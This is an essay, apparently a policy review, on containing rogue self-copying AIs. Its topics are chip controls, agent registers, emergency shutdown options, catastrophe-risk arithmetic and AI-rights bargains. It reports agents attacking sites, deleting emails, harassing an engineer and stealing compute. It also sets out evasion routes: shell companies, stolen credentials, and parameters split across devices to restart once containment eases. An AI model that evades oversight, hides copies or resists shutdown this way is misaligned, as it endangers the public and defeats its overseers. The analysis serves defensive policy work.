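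A signature proves who sent a message, but not that the sender is well behaved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began signing their messages after one accidentally impersonated another. Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July, and describe one agent that seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Self-copying defenders would also face the same problem as altruistic farms, because effort spent on useful work can't go into growth. Suppose rogue AIs double every three days, while defenders spend a fifth of their effort on defence and so grow a fifth more slowly. If both start with equal numbers, the rogue AIs will outnumber the defenders 16 to 1 after 60 days. People could make up the difference by giving defenders chips and money and denying them to rogue AIs, much as the body feeds its own cells.

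Defenders can also turn into threats. In leukaemia and lymphoma, white blood cells or the cells that produce them multiply out of control. HIV takes over helper T cells, and criminals bribe police officers. A copied defender could go wrong through a copying error, a change in its instructions or manipulation by a rogue AI, and it might still have its credentials and its access to other people's computers. If defenders made a million new copies a week and one in a million went rogue, the defence would add one rogue AI to the influx every week, and a larger defence would add more. It would be safer for a trusted organisation to make and test every copy, but the defence would grow more slowly.

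## Could rogue AIs be cut off from computing power, money and services?

Aligned AIs may struggle to multiply as fast as rogue ones, but the people who own chips and networks can refuse to let rogue AIs use them. A rogue AI needs a chip and electricity to run, and a network connection to reach other systems. Unless it steals all of these, it also needs money and someone willing to sell to it.

Advanced chips are the easiest resource to control. Nvidia designs most of those used for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Most of the chips go to large data centres that governments can find. Electricity and internet access are much harder to control because thousands of companies supply them. So is trade, since millions of businesses could sell a rogue AI something it wants. *AI Loss of Control Incident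 Management* says that an AI would also need factories and robots to operate worldwide, but that it might survive in one region with fewer of these resources.

### How much hardware a rogue AI needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its parameters fit in the memory of its chips. At one byte per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 27 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The table applies this calculation to three open-weight models used in the self-replication tests, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour.

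| Model | Memory for parameters | H100 chips | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 GB | 1 | $48 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | about 120 GB | 2 | $96 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 GB | 10 | $480 |

These are minimums, since the chips also need memory for the text the model is working on. But one loaded copy of the model can serve many agents at once, so a rogue group could have far more agents than chips. Ten H100s draw about 7 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so an electricity supplier would have no reason to notice them. Most jihadist plots in Europe cost less than $10,000, and using one chip for a year would cost not much more than that, about $17,500.

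Compressing each parameter to half a byte makes a model slightly worse but would let the smallest of these models run on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Much weaker devices, such as the television boxes in Anthropic's test, are too slow for now.

Whether such a small operation would be dangerous depends on what the model can do. So far, researchers have shown the smallest Qwen copying itself only onto easy targets. If open models stay only months behind the best ones, in two years ten chips will be able to run much more capable models than they can today.

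### Checks on customers who rent chips

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, the companies and their foreign resellers would have had to collect the kind of customer information other industries already collect. In March 2025 the policy database AGORA still listed the rule as unfinished in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. A rogue AI might have avoided the checks by posing as an American.

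The Commerce Department has since acted on a narrower problem. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy. Under a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold for computing power equals about 750 H100s.

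Suppliers are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed in a data centre, if the data centre later rents them to a restricted company.

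This is customer due diligence for computing power, but it is meant to find Chinese owners. A rogue AI that rented chips through a shell company in the United States would not trigger the licence requirement, no matter how many it used. Even if the same threshold applied to every customer, 750 chips could hold 750 copies of the smallest model in the table, or 75 of the largest. A threshold low enough to catch a ten-chip operation would also cover many university laboratories and start-ups.

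The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department previously said export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The department had also pressed Congress for a law on remote access, apparently believing it needed one.

### Tracking the chips themselves

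Smuggled chips could end up with owners who ignore such rules. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

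Companies could comply by allowing inspections, certifying where their chips are, or using chips that answer a signal. With the last method, a trusted server can send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a built-in key and sends back. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look closer.

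The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud companies to use its own software for verifying chips' identity and location. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that this software already covers more than 100,000 chips.

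With tracking, a government can know where a chip is and whom to contact about it, but not what the chip is running. If a rogue AI rented or hacked a chip in an authorised data centre, the chip would still pass every location check.

### Identifying agents and their payments

Banks identify the owner of an account, not the person or program giving the payment instructions. A rogue AI could therefore use a stolen account, a human accomplice or a shell company, and it could hold cryptocurrency without a bank. To screen agents' payments, banks would need a reliable way to tell which agent is paying and on whose behalf. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards as part of the infrastructure still missing for AI agents.

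Some of the technology for cutting off rogue AIs exists, since companies can already give agents digital identities and control which tools and data they can reach. But Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that these systems establish only that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, not who is legally responsible for it.

### A register that excludes unknown agents

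Blycha and colleagues propose a legal register for AI agents, which would work roughly as follows:

1. An agent's owner registers it, which ties it to an identified person or company.
2. The registration includes legal terms that software can read, setting out what the agent may do.
3. Each time the agent acts, software checks the act against those terms and the laws that apply.
4. If someone revokes the registration, the agent loses its authority to act. Blycha and colleagues call this a legal kill switch.

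One proposal is for organisations to deal only with registered agents, so that an unregistered copy of a rogue AI would have nobody to trade with. These refusals would resemble those in Chassang's farming game, except that courts could fine companies that deal with unregistered agents.

But exclusion would have to be almost universal. If 95% of sellers check the register, an agent that approaches them at random will need an average of 20 attempts to find one that doesn't, which software can make very quickly. A rogue AI could also steal a registered agent's credentials or pay someone to register it.

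Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. The obvious example is an open-weight model running on hardware that doesn't check the register. Revoking an agent's registration removes its permission to act, but the program can keep running.

### Giving AIs something to lose

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the difficulty of working out which AI did something. In its example, a user lets an AI agent improve a home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other AIs. Months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. No AI admits to authorising this, and some of those involved no longer exist.

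They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. The law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate, so investigators could trace every such action to the human owners. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant other AIs limited permissions.

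Arbel and colleagues expect the managers to be careful about whom they trust, because a disloyal AI with broad permissions could steal the A-corp's computing power or get it sued. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear, and those that remained would act like agents with consistent goals. Courts could then influence the remaining A-corps by threatening to take their property, whether or not the AIs cared about the law.

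Suppose an A-corp owns $1 million and would have a 20% chance of losing it all if it committed a theft. The expected loss is $200,000, so any theft worth less than that would lose it money on average. For an A-corp with $1,000 the expected loss is only $200, and a court can take nothing from an AI that owns nothing. The threat of losing assets therefore works best on AIs that have built up wealth legally, and it does little to deter AIs that are already rogue and running on stolen computing power.

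Another objection, which Arbel and colleagues discuss, is the treacherous turn, in which a misaligned AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. An AI that expected to get beyond the reach of courts would not fear losing its property, and an A-corp would have let it build up resources legally until then.

### Emergency options against a worldwide rogue AI

If a rogue AI has already spread around the world, governments may need faster measures than registers and lawsuits. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three such measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He considered only a rogue AI that posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He thought local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, would probably be better where authorities know which computers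 the AI is using.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, where they produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The walls of data centres might also protect the chips inside. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

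Another option is to shut down the internet, but it has few central points to attack. One of the more promising is the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its main servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disabling the 10–20 largest exchange points, where networks connect, along with key undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private connections would remain, though, and people would also have to hunt the AI without the internet.

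The third option is to use other AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto the computers a rogue AI was using and waste processing power. In the population model, this mainly lowers the replication rate, b. If b is 0.2 and the removal rate is 0.1, the vermin would have to cut b by more than half before the rogue population could level off. They would also slow the legitimate work of the computers' owners, as the Welchia worm did. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

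A "hunter/killer AI" would instead try to delete the rogue AI from each computer. It might need as much independence as its target to win, which would make it harder for people to control. But its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to fight for every computer. Vermeer thought AI tools were more likely to work than the other two options, but called them highly speculative. He concluded that existing tools may not be effective and that governments should plan together before a crisis.

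### Containment and dormant copies

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* divides the response into two stages, containment and neutralisation. Containment stops the AI from operating freely by cutting off what it depends on. Neutralisation then removes the AI. This must happen before the authorities restore what they shut down, or the danger will return.

Containment has three levels. The lowest affects at most a single data centre. The next can include shutting down cloud regions or parts of the internet, and the highest includes cutting off power over wide areas. The framework recommends either of the higher levels only when the incident causes roughly as much damage as the response would. By this standard, authorities would not shut down a cloud region over a few rogue AIs that did little harm.

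Neutralisation may be the harder stage. In a scenario from the framework, a rogue AI could split up its parameters and hide the pieces on many people's devices. A small program would monitor the news for signs that containment was easing, then reassemble the AI and restart it with a prewritten prompt. The AI would first need access to the devices, and it might run very slowly once restarted. But while dormant, it would need no data-centre chips and do almost nothing that defenders could detect, much like HIV in a resting cell.

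Suppose a 120-gigabyte model is split into 1,000 pieces, with 20 copies of each piece on different devices. If defenders clean half of the devices at random, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one copy of every piece survives. If they clean 90%, about 120 pieces will be lost and the model will be unusable. But Conficker infections fell by only 37% a year, and at that rate cleaning 90% of the devices would take about five years.

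If a rogue AI is based on an open-weight model, anyone can download the model again, so the AI needs to hide only its instructions and notes. Those could fit in an ordinary email attachment.

Vermeer's hunter/killer AI might help find dormant copies, and according to the framework it would be more useful for this than for containment. The framework's only certain method is to leave some containment measures in place indefinitely. Replacing the networks and computers would come close, but the framework describes a government as unlikely to do this unless the incident had come close to threatening human survival.

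### What denial could achieve

Financial controls limit the size of criminal and terrorist organisations more reliably than they prevent cheap attacks, and denying rogue AIs computing power would probably work similarly. A rogue population that needed 100,000 chips would have to rent or steal them from many large data centres, whose owners could notice, while one that needed ten could hide among ordinary customers.

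Limiting the population's size still helps when removal fails. In the population model, when the removal rate fell to 0.1, a population of 10 grew to about 10,800 in a year. If rogue AIs can get only 1,000 chips and each needs one, the population stops growing at 1,000 after about 29 weeks. If each needs ten chips, it stops at 100 after about nine weeks.

The limit is weaker if rogue AIs can use untracked computers, and it weakens as developers fit more ability into smaller models. If the hardware needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that needs ten chips today could be replaced in a little over three years by an equally able one that needs a single chip. The same 1,000 chips could then run ten times as many rogue AIs.

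## Would suppression without elimination be enough?

A shortage of chips might hold the rogue population at 100 or 1,000, but whether people could live with that many depends on how much harm the survivors do in an ordinary year and whether they could ever do something irreversible. A defence could keep yearly losses small for decades and then fail once in a way that people couldn't recover from.

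### Harm in an ordinary year

Societies live with crime, and most people live with a latent virus, because the harm is limited. A murder is irreversible for the victim, but everyone else survives and the police can learn from it.

The rogue agents seen so far have mostly done harm of this kind. The agent that deleted a Meta safety director's emails is one of three that Krueger lists from three weeks in early 2026. Another published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, and the third reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger treats these incidents as a warning of worse to come, but each did little damage.

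A lasting population would cost more. If 100 rogue AIs each stole the use of one data-centre chip, their victims would lose about $1.75 million a year in rent. If each extorted as much as LockBit, about $125 million a year, the total would be $12.5 billion. That would be a serious crime problem, but a rich country could bear it. Harm of this kind grows roughly in proportion to the number of rogue AIs.

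### How a small risk adds up

Now suppose that each rogue AI has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. The figure is invented, since nobody knows the true one. If p is that chance, N the number of rogue AIs and T the number of years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^(NT) ≈ 1 − e^(−pNT)

| Rogue AIs | Risk per year | Risk per century |
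|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% |

The formula uses the total years of rogue operation, so 100 AIs that survive all year add the same risk as a population that stays at 100 while defenders remove some AIs and new ones replace them. In the population model, lowering the removal rate from 0.7 to 0.25 raised the settled population from 10 to 100. That increase raises the risk per century from 1% to nearly 10%, although people might notice little change in an ordinary year.

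Several years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose 100 rogue AIs operated for ten years, or 1,000 AI-years, without causing one. If each AI had a 0.3% annual risk of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance of that record. Yet at that risk, the 100 AIs together would have a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. Ruling out an annual risk per AI much above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 AI-years, and by then a catastrophe would quite possibly have happened.

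### What would change the sum

The calculation assumes that the AIs succeed or fail independently. If they are copies of one model, they may all have the necessary ability or all lack it. Suppose there is a 99% chance that none of them could ever cause a catastrophe, and a 1% chance that each would do so with a probability of one in 1,000 a year. The average annual risk per AI is still one in 100,000, but the risk from 100 AIs over a century is now about 1% instead of 9.5%, because there is a 99% chance that they would never succeed, however long they had.

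Cooperation has the opposite effect. If causing a catastrophe requires two rogue AIs to work together, the risk depends on the number of possible pairs. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 AIs and about 50 million among 10,000, so a population 100 times larger would be about 10,000 times as dangerous, as long as the risk stayed small.

A minority of rogue AIs could also be much more dangerous than the average. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, 3% of rogue AIs are destructive. If only those could cause a catastrophe, each would need a one in 3,000 chance of causing one per year to give the same overall risk. Defenders who could identify the destructive AIs would then reduce the risk more by removing them than by removing half of the population at random, but those AIs would have good reason to look like the others.

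The assumption of constant risk matters most over long periods. Any constant risk, however small, eventually makes a catastrophe almost certain. Suppose 100 rogue AIs together start with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If better defences halved that risk every decade, the chance of them ever causing one would be only about 1.5%. If rising capability doubled the risk every year instead, the chance would reach about 64% within ten years. Suppression can therefore work permanently only if defences keep improving faster than rogue AIs do.

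### Would rogue AIs settle for survival?

A mafia that lives on extortion needs shopkeepers with money, and many parasites do worse if they kill their hosts too quickly. Rogue AIs currently need people too. They run on chips from a supply chain that spans several countries, and people maintain the power stations and replace failed equipment. An AI that killed everyone today would probably soon stop running.

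That protection would disappear if AIs could run their own industry. Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that an AI able to do physical work through robots would no longer need humans, and could have an incentive to get rid of them so that nobody could turn it off. Even before then, an AI could pay or threaten a small workforce to do the work it needed while doing great harm to everyone else.

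Rogue AIs may also try to take over before they are strong enough to expect to succeed. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that an AI facing deletion may prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who made a similar point about a model that expects its developer to replace it within months.

Strong suppression could make such gambles more attractive. At a removal rate of 0.7 a week, a rogue AI lasts about ten days on average, so it gives up little by attempting something desperate. Lessing advises punishing violent drug cartels much harder than quiet ones, but this is difficult to apply to rogue AIs if defenders delete every one they find. Still, if faster removal cut the population to a tenth, the total risk would fall unless each remaining AI became at least ten times as dangerous.

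Leaving quiet AIs alone would also be dangerous, because an AI that hides when it would lose may attack once it has better hardware or has learned more. Cosa Nostra kept a low profile after the 1990s too, but nobody expected it to become cleverer than the Italian state.

### The case for a bargain

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs something to lose. It considers AIs that can plan strategically, have some power in the real world and want different things from humans. Under current law, such an AI is its developer's property. The developer would rather have a model that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%, so it will shut down or retrain the 40% model. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives humans more reason to act first.

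They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace than at war. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The first number in each pair is the payoff to humans and the second is the payoff to AIs.

| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
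| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If humans don't attack, AIs get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If humans attack, AIs get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

Threatening AIs with punishment changes little, because they already expect to be shut down. A promise never to shut them down is hard to believe, since humans might break it later. A court couldn't enforce a treaty in which humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue.

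Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, which companies already have. For example, humans could give an AI computing power in exchange for a new medicine, and the AI could use that power for its own purposes. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would expect more deals if they stayed at peace.

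Suppose trade is worth 0.1 a year to each side and has a 95% chance of continuing each year. Its total expected value is 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2, so peace is now worth 5 to each side, more than the 4 from a surprise attack. If the chance of continuing is only 85%, trade is worth about 0.7 and attacking is better again. Even at 95%, attacking is still the best response to an opponent who attacks, so peace also depends on each side expecting the other to keep it.

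### How far trade could protect people

A bargain also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful even to AIs that are better at everything. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, and filing that takes it an hour would take a person two and a half hours. At $15 an hour, the person would charge $37.50 for the filing, so the AI gains by hiring the person and spending that hour designing drugs.

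This works only while AI labour is scarce. If the AI can rent another chip for $2 an hour to run a copy that does the filing, it has no reason to pay a person more than 80 cents an hour. A chip shortage would raise chip prices and restore some demand for human work. Even then, trade has to be worth more to the AIs than the land, energy and factories they could take by force. Salib and Goldstein claim only that useful trade could last much longer than many people expect.

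Bengio objects that deals hold only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other, and a superintelligent AI might have that confidence. The best reply is that a bargain could still help while the two sides are more evenly matched, which is also when suppression is most likely to work. But the bargain would not help if AIs used that time to prepare for a war they expected to win.

AIs might also spend their earnings on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein discuss this risk and argue that the rights would do more good than harm wherever they had any effect. As with A-corps, property would also give courts a way to punish AIs for violence, fraud or seizing power.

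The main benefit for suppression would probably be that fewer AIs would escape, because an AI that could earn computing power legally would have less reason to. But the game has only two players, while a rogue population could have thousands. If 97% of them accepted a deal and the destructive 3% refused, most of the catastrophic risk might remain.

### Good AIs against bad ones

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for suppression in a January 2024 interview with TIME. He said that if someone built a badly behaved AI, by accident or on purpose, "smarter, good AIs" would take it down, as police and armies do with human threats. He favoured publishing AI models openly so that progress would be as fast as possible and people with bad intentions would always be behind.

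He also expects far fewer bad AIs than his critics do. He thinks humans want to dominate because they evolved in social hierarchies, not because they are intelligent, and that nobody would have a reason to build that desire into an AI. He also sees restrictions themselves as a danger. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power in proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else.

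LeCun has kept to this position. In a speech at UN Open Source Week, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he called the dangers of AI "very widely overstated" and said human-level AI would not arrive in the next two or three years. He told Brown University (2026) that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to it.

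But a rogue AI may not need human-level ability in everything. In the UN speech, LeCun made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he accepts that current systems can invent new things to some extent. Breaking into computers and copying software depend heavily on coding, and some models have already done both against easy targets.

TIME's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which good AIs would not have if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly. His reply is fair for a lone gunman, whom the police can outnumber and outgun. It is less convincing if rogue AIs are almost as good as the defenders' AIs, because the defenders would then depend mainly on having more computing power.

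Bengio replies to the good-AI argument that a well-meaning owner does not guarantee a well-behaved AI, because an AI may pursue a harmless goal by harmful means. He adds that even a large majority of good AIs could lose if the attacker can choose a weapon that favours attack. His main example is a biological weapon, which an AI could develop in secret and release all at once, while defenders were still looking for a cure. An AI trying to eliminate humanity would not have to worry, as human attackers do, that the disease will reach their own side.

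LeCun responded at the time by citing a RAND study that found no evidence that the models then available made bioweapon attacks easier to plan. He accepted that future systems would be "a different story", so the study cannot settle the question now. A better answer is that a pathogen has to be physically made. Governments can restrict access to laboratories and made-to-order DNA. Like the body's barriers, better ventilation and stockpiles of protective equipment can be in place before anyone knows which disease is coming. But the majority's advantage depends on building such defences in advance, because more AIs searching for a cure may not find one in time.

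### Defenders who have to obey the law

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* takes a less confident position than either LeCun or Bengio. It concludes that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain, so a world with many AIs could face an existential threat even if developers had learned how to align them. One reason is that defenders have to obey the law, while rogue AIs can hack, steal and blackmail.

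Legal and political limits could also make it hard to stop a rogue AI. An AI that worked for the police could act only after the rogue AI had broken a law, and the rogue AI might gain a great deal of power through persuasion and legal business alone. If it operated from abroad, sending a military AI after it could look like an act of war. Some owners might even want their AI to take over, and would refuse permission to stop it.

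Police have always faced opponents who ignore the law, and they usually keep those opponents suppressed, partly because police who stay within the law get more cooperation. Legislatures can also give defenders new powers, as Italy did against the mafia. But Italy acted only after two prominent murders, and laws against a fast-growing population of rogue AIs would have to be ready beforehand. Wider powers would also make a defending AI more dangerous if it went wrong.

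### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) offers a more formal reason to expect a majority to keep its position. The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, because an extra move never hurts.

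Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. He assumes that whatever strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with equal resources, helped by aligned AI, could use a similar one. If the AI invests in a profitable company, for example, so can they. The humans have enough resources to form 99 such groups, and each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans keep 99% of the total.

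He then lists eleven ways this could fail. He considers the most important to be a failure of alignment itself, because people who cannot build aligned AI have nothing with which to copy an unaligned AI's strategy. Several others bear directly on suppression:

- **Fragility.** Humans need food, clean air and protection from disease, so an AI that needs none of these can threaten them with a plague. As a last resort, Christiano suggests, people could go into some form of storage until it was safe to revive them. He thinks this will almost certainly be unnecessary.
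- **Threats.** A group with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it received half. The majority could not copy this. Christiano had no firm view on how serious the problem was, but thought it might be a big deal.
- **Recklessness.** An AI that does not mind a risk of extinction can use methods that careful people must avoid. He thought this a smaller problem, because causing extinction on purpose seemed much easier than causing it by accident.
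- **Spending.** If unaligned AI puts everything into gaining future influence and humans put in only a tenth, the AI makes about 9% of the total investment with 1% of the resources. The majority could recover some of this by taxing savings.

In the comments, Wei Dai also objected that an AI that respects its users' wishes will respect their mistakes too, and that users may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve of copying it. Christiano answered that users could give a much broader instruction, such as telling the AI to gain resources while keeping its users in control. That requires an AI they can trust with a plan they don't fully understand.

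A surprise attack is also hard to copy. To copy it, the majority would have to destroy the rogue AI first, which it cannot do without knowing that the AI exists.

Christiano concludes that the assumption is not strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He adds that a majority need not copy a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing harm. This argument for suppression depends on the majority being able to find the minority in time. His 99% is a share of influence over the future, so losing the other 1% would be a small loss, whereas a 1% chance of extinction puts everything at risk.

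### Krueger's doubt

David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable, says he has never seen a satisfactory argument that a few rogue AIs are tolerable. He objects to research that treats misbehaviour in about 1% of cases as a good result. One percent of a million agents is 10,000. If all of these were rogue, the invented rate above would imply nearly a 10% risk of catastrophe every year. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because most lapses are far less serious than escaping human control, but a low percentage is still not reassuring by itself.

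Krueger illustrates the worry with a scenario exercise he attended in Washington, based on *AI 2027*. An AI went rogue very visibly, and the players responded by shutting down AI worldwide. Doing this properly took a few months, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. Most participants agreed afterwards that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else.

This is an anecdote about a game whose outcome depended on what the players believed a superintelligent AI could do. The players had also switched off the AIs that might have fought the rogue one. Krueger acknowledges that the result is less clear if other AIs are still running, but thinks they might need to be as capable as the rogue one and free to act at superhuman speed. He asks whether people would then have to keep building more powerful AIs and giving them more control, in case a rogue one was still hiding.

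His own answer is a global shutdown of advanced AI development, which governments would enforce by controlling or eliminating the chips it needs. A shutdown would avoid the problem in the exercise if it came before anyone had built an AI capable of surviving in hiding. If it came later, governments would have to either leave some powerful AIs running or search for the hidden one without their help.
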